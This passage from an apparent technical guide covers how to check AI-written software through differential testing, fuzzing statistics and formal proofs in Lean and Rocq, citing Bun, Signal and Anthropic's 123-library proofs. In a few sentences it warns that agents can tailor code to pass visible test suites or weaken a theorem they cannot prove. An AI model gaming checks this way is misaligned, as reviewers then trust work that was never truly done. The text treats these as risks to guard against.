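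The script can also easily record the time and memory each request uses, and report any request that takes, say, twice as long as before. It should include some very large and deeply nested inputs, because a slowdown like the one in Ladybird's parser doesn't show up on small ones.

Concurrent requests are harder to compare. When two customers buy the last ticket at the same moment, the result may depend on which request reaches the database first. A clean comparison needs identical, repeatable conditions, which remove most of this variation. The team should therefore run a separate test with many simultaneous requests and check rules that must hold in any order, such as "the program never sells the same ticket twice".

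Security can also get worse without any change in the outputs being compared. The new program could write passwords to a log file. It could also accept a forged request that the old one would have rejected, which the comparison would probably miss because ordinary traffic contains few forged requests. The comparison is no better than ordinary tests at revealing a planted back door, so it doesn't replace having a person read the permissions code.

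### When there is no old program

Software built from scratch has no predecessor to compare with. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey alternatives, including formal models and rules about how outputs should relate to each other. For example, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results. Reviewers can check this rule without knowing the correct results, but a search that always returns nothing would pass.

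A team could have a different model write a second version from the same specification and compare the two. This would be most practical for a small critical part, such as the tax calculation. Disagreements are useful even if neither version has a bug, since they often show that the specification can be read two ways. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions may contain the same error. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written by students at two universities from one specification contained many of the same errors. Yang and colleagues saw no such overlap between compilers, and they suggest this is because compilers differ so much internally. Programs written by two language models trained on much the same public code may be more like the students' programs than the compilers in this respect.

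Products that follow a public standard can use its conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation should pass. In March, when Ladybird replaced its engine for matching text patterns, it imported the pattern tests from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Suites like these are valuable because other people wrote the expected values, often in response to a real bug. But agents can tailor code to pass a public suite, as they can with any visible test, and Regehr's figures show how much a 99% pass rate can leave out.

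For most business software, the best substitute is a simple, slow reference model. Suppose the new billing program stores running totals so that it can answer quickly. The reference model would ignore speed and recalculate each bill from the full list of transactions, perhaps in 200 lines. A person could read all of it in an hour and check it against the contract, and the team could then compare its bills with the full program's for millions of generated customers. *An Effective Test Strategy*, a 1985 report, describes random tests that compare a program with a simulation of what it should do. It reports that building the tests always took much less time than writing the program, and that the resulting programs seemed about as free of bugs as formal verification would have made them. That is one programmer's opinion, and the reference model itself still has to be correct.

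After the first release, a team can compare each new version of the program with the previous one. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe engineers at Google doing this by running both versions on the same input. The team can do this even if nobody knows whether all the earlier outputs were right. As McKeeman pointed out, recording a wrong answer does no harm to the program. If the answer later changes, one of the two versions must have been wrong, and someone can find out which.

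## Fuzzing and what a run without failures shows

A team with no old program to compare against can still fuzz its new one. The team can run it on billions of machine-generated inputs and watch for failures, such as crashes, that can be recognized without knowing the correct output. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, has reported more than 50,000 bugs. But a run can also end without a failure, and whoever signs off on the code has to know how much that shows about it.

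### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Someone first writes a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments and calls the code under test. The team also supplies a few valid inputs, called seeds, such as real invoice files. The fuzzer then repeats a loop, often thousands of times a second:

1. It picks a seed and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a chunk.
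2. It runs the harness on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
3. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it discards the input.
4. If the program failed, the fuzzer saves the input, and a tool shortens it for as long as the failure persists.

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that a coverage-guided fuzzer gets gradually deeper into a program by keeping the inputs that reach new code. Suppose a billing program accepts only files that start with the letters BILL, and checks the letters one at a time. Four random bytes would match about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer that randomly changes one of the four bytes at a time gets the first letter right about once in 1,024 tries. The fuzzer keeps that input because it reaches the check on the second letter, then makes further changes to it. Finding all four letters this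 way takes roughly 4,000 tries.

If the program compares all four letters in one step, a half-right guess reaches no new code, so the advantage disappears. Teams work around this by giving the fuzzer a dictionary, a list of words such as BILL to insert.

### What counts as a failure

A fuzzer needs an oracle that works on inputs nobody has seen before.

| Oracle | What it reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
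| Crash | The program stops unexpectedly | A text file with an odd number of bytes |
| Time or memory limit | The program hangs or uses too much memory | Nested brackets that double the work at each level |
| Memory checker | The program touches memory it shouldn't, even if it carries on | Reading one byte past the end of a list |
| Assertion | The program breaks a rule that someone wrote into the code | Stock falls below zero |
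| Second program | Two programs give different answers | The new parser rejects a file that the old one accepts |

Memory checkers matter because many memory errors don't cause a crash. A program that reads one byte too far usually continues with a wrong value, and a fuzzer without a checker would miss the error. AddressSanitizer, a widely used checker, adds checks to the compiled program that stop it when the error occurs. Bun's team already ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change before the port. Rust prevents most such errors, but a checker is still useful for the "unsafe" blocks, which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code, and for the C and C++ libraries that Bun uses. A related tool, LeakSanitizer, finds memory that a program never gives back. By bundling a 60-module test project 2,000 times, Sumner showed that the old version of Bun leaked about 3 MB each time, which would have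 gone unnoticed in a single run.

*Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls crash oracles "sound but not complete". A crash shows that something is wrong, but a program can be wrong without crashing. The shipping function that charges $5 on a $50 order never crashes, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would not report it. Nor would it report a missing permission check that sends data to the wrong customer.

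Three of Bun's regressions show which bugs fuzzing is likely to find. One crashed Bun on text in a two-byte encoding that had an odd number of bytes, and a fuzzer would probably find that quickly. Another printed a stray "r" after package names, which no crash oracle or memory checker can detect. A third crashed Bun on projects with more than about 270,000 long file names, but few fuzzers would build an input that large because they favour small inputs that run fast.

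To catch wrong answers, a fuzzer needs better oracles. The harness can check the shop's free-shipping rule and compare the program's output with an older program's. But if the comparison finds a one-cent difference, the two programs could still differ by more on other inputs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) points out that differential fuzzing gives no guarantee about the worst case.

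### When to stop

A fuzzer can run forever, so teams need a rule for stopping. Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme give the example of stopping when the fuzzer finds fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme found that an estimate based on it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

Böhme proposed borrowing a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches a thousand insects in a rainforest, many of them the only one of their species in the net, can be fairly sure that there are more species still to find. If every species has turned up dozens of times, there are probably few left. In fuzzing, each input is an insect and each location in the code is a species. Let n be the number of inputs so far and f₁ the number of locations that exactly one input has reached. The chance that the next input reaches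 somewhere new is then about

f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher. If the n inputs are put in a random order, the last one made a discovery only if it reached a location that no other input reached. If no input reached more than one of the f₁ such locations, then f₁ of the n inputs reached one, so the chance that the last input is among them is f₁/n. The next input has almost the same chance of making a discovery.

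Suppose a fuzzer has run a billion inputs and reached 40 code locations exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new location is 40 / 1,000,000,000, or 4 in 100 million. The team can expect to run about 25 million more inputs before the next discovery, which takes about 42 minutes at 10,000 inputs a second.

The same number is also an upper bound on the chance of a new failure, because Böhme counts a failure as a discovery even if it happens in code that has run before. Most discoveries are harmless, so the chance of a failure should be well below 4 in 100 million. This bound covers only failures that the oracles can detect.

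Böhme tried the method on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had run exactly once, which gives an estimated chance of 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths and the chance was 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, which might have persuaded someone to keep going, but the estimate implied a wait of about 15 minutes for the next one. A companion formula suggested that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths it could reach, leaving about 100, but it found nearly 300 more over the next six days. None of them led to a crash.

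The rule of three gives a tighter limit for failures alone. If a billion independent inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that at most 3 in a billion such inputs fail. The Good–Turing estimate is larger because it covers all new behaviour, which makes it more useful for deciding whether to continue fuzzing. Both calculations assume that every input comes from the same fixed source, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes how it generates inputs based on the coverage of earlier ones.

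### Why learning spoils the estimate

In the billing program, the fuzzer might spend its first 990 million inputs failing to get past the check for BILL. It might then succeed, keep the successful input as a seed, and spend the last 10 million inputs exploring the billing code. If all 40 of the locations reached exactly once come from those last inputs, the formula still gives 40 in a billion, but the current rate of discovery is closer to 40 in 10 million, a hundred times higher.

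As a greybox fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so residual risk estimates designed for fuzzers that don't learn come out much too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to the acceptable level might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

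The estimate can also be too high, because one input often reaches many new locations at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which a program's hundredth input takes a long, unusual path. The number of locations reached exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated chance of a discovery rises from 4% to over 1,000%. The paper instead counts the inputs that reached such locations. If five inputs account for all 40 locations in the billion-input run, the estimate falls to 5 in a billion.

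This works well when the fuzzer doesn't learn. On the database SQLite, the true chance of a discovery fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. Lee and Böhme's estimate reached that level after seven minutes, while the original estimate took almost six hours.

With learning switched on, no available estimator is reliable. Lee and Böhme tested three on eight programs. One gave estimates more than 100 times too low on every program. The best gave estimates that were too high on every program, by a factor of about 2 to almost 700. Overestimating is the safer mistake, but nobody should sign a bound that could be off by a factor of 700 in either direction.

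A team can get a defensible upper limit on the failure rate by fuzzing in two stages. It first lets the fuzzer learn for as long as seems worthwhile and fixes the bugs found. It then freezes the seeds, switches off the learning and runs a fresh set of random inputs on the release version. These inputs come independently from a fixed source, so the rule of three applies. If 100 million of them run without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 3 in 100 million inputs generated this way would cause a failure that its oracles can detect.

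### Each further bug costs more

Running the fuzzer for longer lowers the estimate, but the returns shrink rapidly. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs that took more than four years of processor time. They found that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time, but that a team wanting to find more bugs in the same time might have to double its machines for each additional bug. They simulated the extra machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs and ignored the overhead of coordinating them, so real campaigns would need even more machines.

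The likely reason is that fuzzing finds the easy bugs first. Suppose a program has three bugs left, and a random input has a 1 in a million chance of triggering the first, a 1 in 10 million chance of triggering the second and a 1 in 100 million chance of triggering the third. The first takes about a million inputs to find, the second 10 million and the third 100 million.

The difficulty of finding new bugs also hinders attackers. Böhme and Falk imagine a company whose fuzzers have stopped finding bugs. It rents a hundred times as many machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase in machines to find up to five more in a month. But bugs that someone has already found take little computing to find again, so customers who haven't installed the fixes are easy to attack.

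The attacker may also use a different method and find what the fuzzer missed, as other tools did after Csmith. In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), AI agents studied past bugs in Chrome's V8 engine and looked for similar ones. V8's developers already fuzz it, but the agents found 40 bugs, three of them duplicates. Several were complex logic errors that ordinary fuzzing rarely finds. The budget covered less than a quarter of the past bugs collected as starting points. If a team's fuzzer has stopped finding bugs, new seeds, a new harness or a stricter oracle will probably find more than another month of the same fuzzing.

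### The fuzzer's inputs are not the users' inputs

All these numbers describe the inputs that one fuzzer generates from one set of seeds and runs through one harness. They don't measure how often the program will fail for its users. In a footnote, Böhme limits all the statistical claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

Suppose the billing program fails on any invoice with more than 500 items. The fuzzer might produce such an invoice once in ten billion tries, while a wholesaler sends one every morning. The fuzzer's failure rate can also be much higher than the rate users see, because the fuzzer may crash the program thousands of times an hour with garbage that no customer would send. To estimate the failure rate for users, a team needs the operational profile, which it can observe in a staged release.

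Attackers choose their inputs deliberately. An attacker who has worked out one input that crashes the server can send it every time, even if a fuzzer would produce it only once in a billion tries. A fuzzer is also unlikely to reveal a back door that opens on a 16-character password if the program compares the password in one step. Random changes will almost never produce the password, and nothing would crash if they did.

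### What Bun's fuzzing supports

Bun's team was fuzzing the program's built-in functions around the clock before the port. Afterwards it added continuous coverage-guided fuzzing of all Bun's parsers, which read 14 kinds of input, including JavaScript, CSS, YAML and Markdown. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude writes a pull request that reproduces and fixes it, and people review the fix. According to Sumner, the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times by July 2026, leading to around 15 pull requests.

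Parsers are well suited to fuzzing because they take raw text from outside and do a self-contained job. Extensive fuzzing led to few fixes, which is good evidence of the parsers' quality.

Dividing 15 bugs by 100 billion runs doesn't give a failure rate, because the fuzzer may have hit the same bug thousands of times before anyone fixed it. Each fix changed the program, so only the runs since the last change are evidence about the current version. When the bugs appeared also matters. If all 15 came in the first billion runs, the other 99 billion are very reassuring, but if three came in the last week, there are probably more to find. The total doesn't show how many of the bugs came from the port and how many were already in the old code.

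The fuzzing doesn't cover the rest of Bun, such as its web server and package installer. Unless the team gave it a stronger oracle than a crash, it also could not detect a parser that misreads a file without crashing. Bun's old parsers could serve as that oracle by running on the same inputs.

A team that has fuzzed its parsers in two stages could sign this statement: "We ran the release version's parsers on 100 million random inputs generated from a fixed set of seeds, with a memory checker and a one-second time limit. No input caused a crash, a memory error or a timeout."

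### Harnesses written by AI

A million-line program may need dozens of harnesses, and preparing them by hand is slow. When Lyu and colleagues set up new libraries for two earlier AI fuzzing tools, the manual work took 8 hours per library for one tool and 12 for the other. Their own system, FuzzAgent, automates the whole process from the source code alone, including building the library, writing the harnesses and assessing the crashes. On 20 C and C++ libraries, it cost an average of $3.17 per library in model fees. It reported 128 bugs, of which 102 were real and new, and developers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. It also reached 45% more branches than OSS-Fuzz's existing harnesses.

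The other 26 were false alarms, which usually happen because the harness misuses the library. Another tool's harness for a video encoder chose between two image formats at random but always set aside only enough memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, the encoder read past the end of the image and crashed deep inside the library, which looked exactly like a library bug. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, only 0.32% of that tool's reports were real bugs.

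False-alarm rates vary widely between systems. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, and many of the false crashes came from harnesses that called internal functions before the library was ready. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), which covered 23 projects, the harness caused 44 of 81 crashes. The system caught those itself. Developers fixed or confirmed 29 of the 42 bugs it reported, rejected two and had not yet judged 11. The AI-written harnesses in *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) produced 14 crashes in 12 hours, all genuine but caused by only three bugs. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they count different things and come from different libraries, but they show that a team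 should have someone confirm each crash before counting it as a defect, as with human readers' reports.

False alarms waste time, but harnesses that hide bugs are a greater concern for a person who signs off because a run had no failures. A Java harness can hide bugs by catching every error the library raises, including the ones that reveal a defect. A harness can also miss code completely, and as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage*, a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the compression library zlib that compiled, ran and called the main compression function, so it passed the usual checks. But it never set the optional file header, so the code that handles the header's extra data could not run, whatever input bytes the fuzzer tried.

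The team should therefore check which functions the fuzzer never ran, starting with the sensitive ones. It should also plant a crash in the code behind each harness and confirm that the fuzzer reports it. *Mutation Analysis* recommends mutation testing with the fuzzer in place of the test suite. If the fuzzer can detect only crashes, it will miss most of the faults planted in the billing arithmetic, and the team can use that result to measure how little its fuzzing can reveal about wrong bills.

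## Proving properties of the critical parts

In formal verification, someone specifies precisely what the code must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. The proof applies to every input that meets its stated conditions, whereas a fuzzer can try a billion inputs and still miss the one an attacker will send. Formal verification used to cost far too much for most software, but AI agents can now write the proofs, which makes it realistic for at least the most dangerous parts of the million-line program.

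### A sort that returns nothing

Suppose a shop wants to list its payments from smallest to largest, and an agent writes this function:

```
function sort(list):
    if list is empty:
        return list
    return insert(first(list), sort(rest(list)))
```

The function sorts a list of payments by sorting everything after the first one, then inserting the first where it belongs. A reviewer might specify that, for every list, each payment in the result is at least as large as the one before it.

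A short proof can establish that the function correctly orders every list of payments, which tests can't do because there are infinitely many lists. An empty list is already in order. If the function correctly orders every list of n payments, it also orders every list of n + 1, because it orders n of them and then uses `insert` to put the remaining payment in the right place. The function therefore works for lists of every length. The agent writes this argument in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, along with a proof that `insert` works, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.

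But this function meets the same specification:

```
function sort(list):
    return empty list
```

An empty list is always in order, so the checker would accept a proof that this useless function is correct. The table shows how a stronger specification rules it out.

| Specification | A wrong program that still meets it | Its result for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The result is in order | One that returns an empty list | nothing |
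| It is in order and contains the same amounts as the input | One that drops repeats | 1, 3 |
| It is in order and contains each amount as often as the input does | None | – |

Even the last specification sets no limit on time or memory, so a function that took a week to sort ten payments would pass.

### Preparing one part for proof

The best parts to prove are those where a failure would be serious and someone can define the right answer exactly, such as the code that moves money between accounts rather than the code that lays out a page.

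The team first isolates the critical part behind a narrow interface. For transfers, that could be a module that has a single function, `transfer(from, to, amount)`, and is the only code allowed to change balances. If other code could also change them, money could go missing even though the proof was valid.

People then read the specification. The earlier example, "a transfer leaves the total unchanged", is too weak, since a function that does nothing would satisfy it. A better version has two cases:

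- If the accounts are different, the amount is positive and the sender has enough money, the sender's balance falls by the amount, the receiver's rises by the same amount and nothing else changes.
- Otherwise, the function refuses the transfer and nothing changes.

This still permits the module to carry out the same request twice, which a shop would probably want to rule out.

Reviewers can look for gaps in a specification by trying to write wrong programs that satisfy it. They can also plant faults in the code, as in mutation testing, and have an agent try to prove that the faulty version meets the specification. If the agent succeeds and the fault matters, the specification is too weak. Reviewers should also ask for an example input that meets all the specification's conditions. If two conditions contradict each other, no input meets both, and the theorem is true of every program.

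Once a person has approved the specification, agents write the code and the proof, revising both until the checker accepts them. The agents must not be able to edit the specification, because an agent stuck on a hard proof could weaken the theorem instead. The team should rerun the checker whenever the code changes. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that run alongside the Signal messaging app's automated tests and flag any change that breaks an expected condition. These proofs cover only the core of Signal's new encryption code.

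Finally, the team lists the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes. Lean can print the axioms a proof uses, which are statements its checker accepts without proof. The team should also reject any proof that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The Ethereum Foundation went further when it audited a claim about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. It catalogued both what the published proofs assumed and what they established. SP1's announcement had listed standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's checker, and less standard ones, such as the correctness of the mechanism that joins separately proved components.

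The list should also cover each step between the proof and the program that customers use. Slides from Lean (2026) describe SampCert, an Amazon library that adds random noise to statistics to protect privacy. It has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, but a custom tool, rather than the Lean compiler, produces the code that Amazon runs. The trusted base therefore includes that tool.

A team that has done all this could sign this statement: "For every pair of accounts and every amount, the transfer module we are releasing meets the attached specification. Lean has checked the proof. We assume that no other code can change balances, and that Lean, the compiler, the database and the hardware work correctly."

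### Reading the specification instead of the code

If the specification is complete, nobody has to read the code or the proof to know that the code meets it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

This saves a lot of reading, because proofs are usually much longer than programs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4, the verified core of an operating system, has 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the ratio at eight to one for CompCert, the largely proved compiler that Csmith tested.

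*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison of proof and specification. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption, including that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. At 400 lines an hour, a person would need 16,250 hours to read the proofs and 65 hours to read the trusted lines. Specifications deserve slower reading, but even at Fagan's 100 lines an hour, the trusted lines would take 260 hours.

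Encryption suits this approach because published standards define the right answer and fast code can be very hard to read. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that the code in use rarely resembles the clean algorithm in the standard. In Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental encryption library, language models wrote every algorithm in assembly, which is very close to machine instructions. The developers can optimise the code as aggressively as they like because each routine has a proof that it matches a Lean specification. The proofs also show that running time doesn't depend on secret data, which an attacker could otherwise learn by timing the program.

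Business rules are harder to specify, because if a billing contract has hundreds of exceptions, its specification must include them too. The 200-line billing reference model described earlier could serve as the specification, and a proof that the fast program always matches it would replace millions of comparisons. But a person would still have to check those 200 lines against the contract.

### How much to prove

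Full functional correctness means the program always does what a complete specification requires. It is the most useful property and usually the hardest to prove, because someone has to write that specification for each program.

The absence of memory errors is a narrower property. It means, for example, that the program never reads past the end of a list or uses memory it has already released. The definition is the same for every program, so nobody has to specify business rules. But a program can have this property and still give wrong results, as the sort that returns an empty list does.

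A bounded check examines every input up to a chosen size. For the sort, a tool might check all lists of up to five payments. That check would miss a function that sorts correctly but discards every payment after the fifth. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Cochell and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of check as a way to find memory errors. The bound matters less when it is larger than any input the program will accept, which the team can ensure by making the program reject larger inputs.

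### What a type checker certifies cheaply

Many programming languages include a type checker, a simple form of proof that takes almost no effort to use. Each time someone compiles the program, the type checker confirms that every function receives and returns the right kinds of data. It can establish that `sort` takes a list of payments and returns a list of payments, but a `sort` that always returned an empty list would also pass.

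Rust's compiler goes further by tracking which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejecting code that might use memory after its owner has released it. It also rejects code that would let two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) change the same data without coordination. If a program tries to read past the end of a list, Rust normally stops it before it can touch the wrong memory, so a memory-safe program can still crash. It can also send a payment to the wrong customer.

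The exception is code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer can do things the compiler can't check, such as follow a raw memory address or call a library written in C. A mistake there can corrupt memory that the safe code uses, so the guarantee for the whole program depends on every unsafe block being right. A million-line program with Bun's 4% share of unsafe code would have 40,000 lines of it, which would take 100 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. A text search can find all the unsafe blocks. Teams can also configure the compiler to refuse unsafe code outside a few named modules, so an agent can't add more elsewhere.

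Types can also enforce some of the team's own rules. For example, the function that deletes a customer could require a `Permission` value that only the permissions module can create. If an agent forgot the permission check, it would have no such value to pass, and the program would not compile. Someone still has to check that the permissions module grants permission only to the right people.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

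The largest test of AI-written proofs so far converted fuzz tests into theorems. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already searched them for bugs.

The team started from the libraries' existing fuzzing harnesses. For each, Claude had to prove that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, memory error or failed assertion in the compiled program. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Rocq's checker accepted the proofs for 239 harnesses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

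The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, which let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

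In some cases Claude had to fix a library before it could complete the proof. The proof then applies only to the fixed version, so it doesn't protect people who still run the old one.

The guarantees have other limits. They cover only what each harness does, so code that no harness calls gets no protection. They apply to single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running on RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use. They also assume a fixed amount of memory and that Linux and the hardware behave as the team modelled them. The proof doesn't cover the same library compiled for an ordinary server. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an effort to close that gap with a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used. Leip notes that proofs about compiled programs also remove the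 need to trust the compiler, as they did in Anthropic's project.

Proofs now take much less labor than they did for seL4. seL4 took 20 person-years. Anthropic's project took a few weeks, and even if all 15 people named on it had worked full-time for four weeks, that would be little more than one person-year. But seL4's developers proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the 123-library proofs show only that a program won't crash. A library that ignored its input and did nothing would satisfy many of those theorems. The new work therefore makes proof practical for a much weaker kind of claim, on far more software. As recently as 2023, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues) described considerable disagreement about whether building proved systems was practical at all.

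Anthropic and Theorem also tried to prove stronger claims. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python's standard interpreter behaves. To test that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This check is worth copying because comparison with a trusted program can reveal errors in a specification that a proof based on it can't.

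### Who writes the specification

If agents can write code and proofs, people may want them to write the specification too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, September 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, did roughly this by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's programming toolkits in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, some of which involved the timing of simultaneous operations.

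Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bugs were real, but argue that this kind of run doesn't show that the code is correct. The proof covers only the model's description of the code and the properties the model chose. If the description leaves out a retry after a network failure, the proof doesn't cover retries. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts. But the earlier audit of Aristotle's translations into Lean supports them, because a proof checker couldn't have detected the unfaithful translations.

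The same system is much safer as a prover, because the checker rejects the proof if the prover makes a mistake. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used it to prove properties of production encryption code. Existing tools translated the Rust code into Lean, existing specification libraries supplied the mathematical targets, and Aristotle and another AI prover worked on the proofs. A sensible division of work is for agents to draft specifications, a different model to look for incorrect programs that satisfy the drafts, and a person to approve the final version.

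Cedar is Amazon's language for rules about who may do what, and clawdbytes (2026) lists its rule engine among the industrial systems verified with Lean. Amazon's engineers prove properties of a simple model of the engine, such as that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. They then use differential testing to compare the model with the faster Rust version that customers run. This comparison is weaker than a proof about the Rust code, but it lets engineers change that code without rewriting the proofs. The proofs don't cover the rules that customers write, so a customer can still give everyone access to everything by mistake.

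### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols that keep the computers in agreement (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

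| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network, disk and users | 11 | A user could hide a second command inside the text of a request |
| Specification | 2 | A server could carry out a request twice if the network duplicated a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could lead the tool to accept an incorrect program |

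One of Verdi's bugs came from assuming that the operating system would deliver a whole request at once. It sometimes delivers only part, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret the fragment.

The three systems were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues looked mainly at the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base. The result is still encouraging for a team with limited time, because the faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, and the researchers' testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. A team should therefore concentrate its tests and fuzzing on the boundary of the proved part, and include duplicated messages, partial requests and restarts after a crash.

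AI-written proofs have the same weakness. Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had a Claude agent attack the library in April 2026. The programmer first removed the theorems so that the agent wouldn't find out the code was proved and give up. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

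It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives had no proofs, and it used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. The theorem about compression couldn't have prevented this, because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send anything.

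The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24. If n was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime set aside only 23 bytes, and the program could write far past the end of them. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to then. The proofs were still valid, but they assumed that the runtime was correct.

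Unproved code around a proved core has also harmed users. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) identified 13 vulnerabilities in two encryption libraries whose developers had used formal verification. Nine were in unverified code, including a confusion over the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number, which caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi also objects that people who read "formally verified" may assume that it applies to the whole library. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* reports that Amazon's verified encryption code has similar gaps, but that Amazon states which portions its proofs cover, rechecks them on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified.

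### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers can accept invalid proofs, although Kleppmann considers this virtually impossible because checkers are small and carefully verified. Openwall (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a repository claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's checker accepted the invalid proof, and so did Nanoda, an independent checker. The proof contained no `sorry` and relied on no axioms, so the usual searches for missing steps would have found nothing wrong. Three days later, a researcher traced the error to a bug in Lean's checker.

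According to a release note (Lean, 2026), the bug let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement, including false ones. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could write a single proof that exploited both. Less than a week earlier, Lean had fixed another bug in the checker, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). An attacker could exploit that bug only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the checker, so teams that followed Lean's advice for checking untrusted proofs were safe from it.

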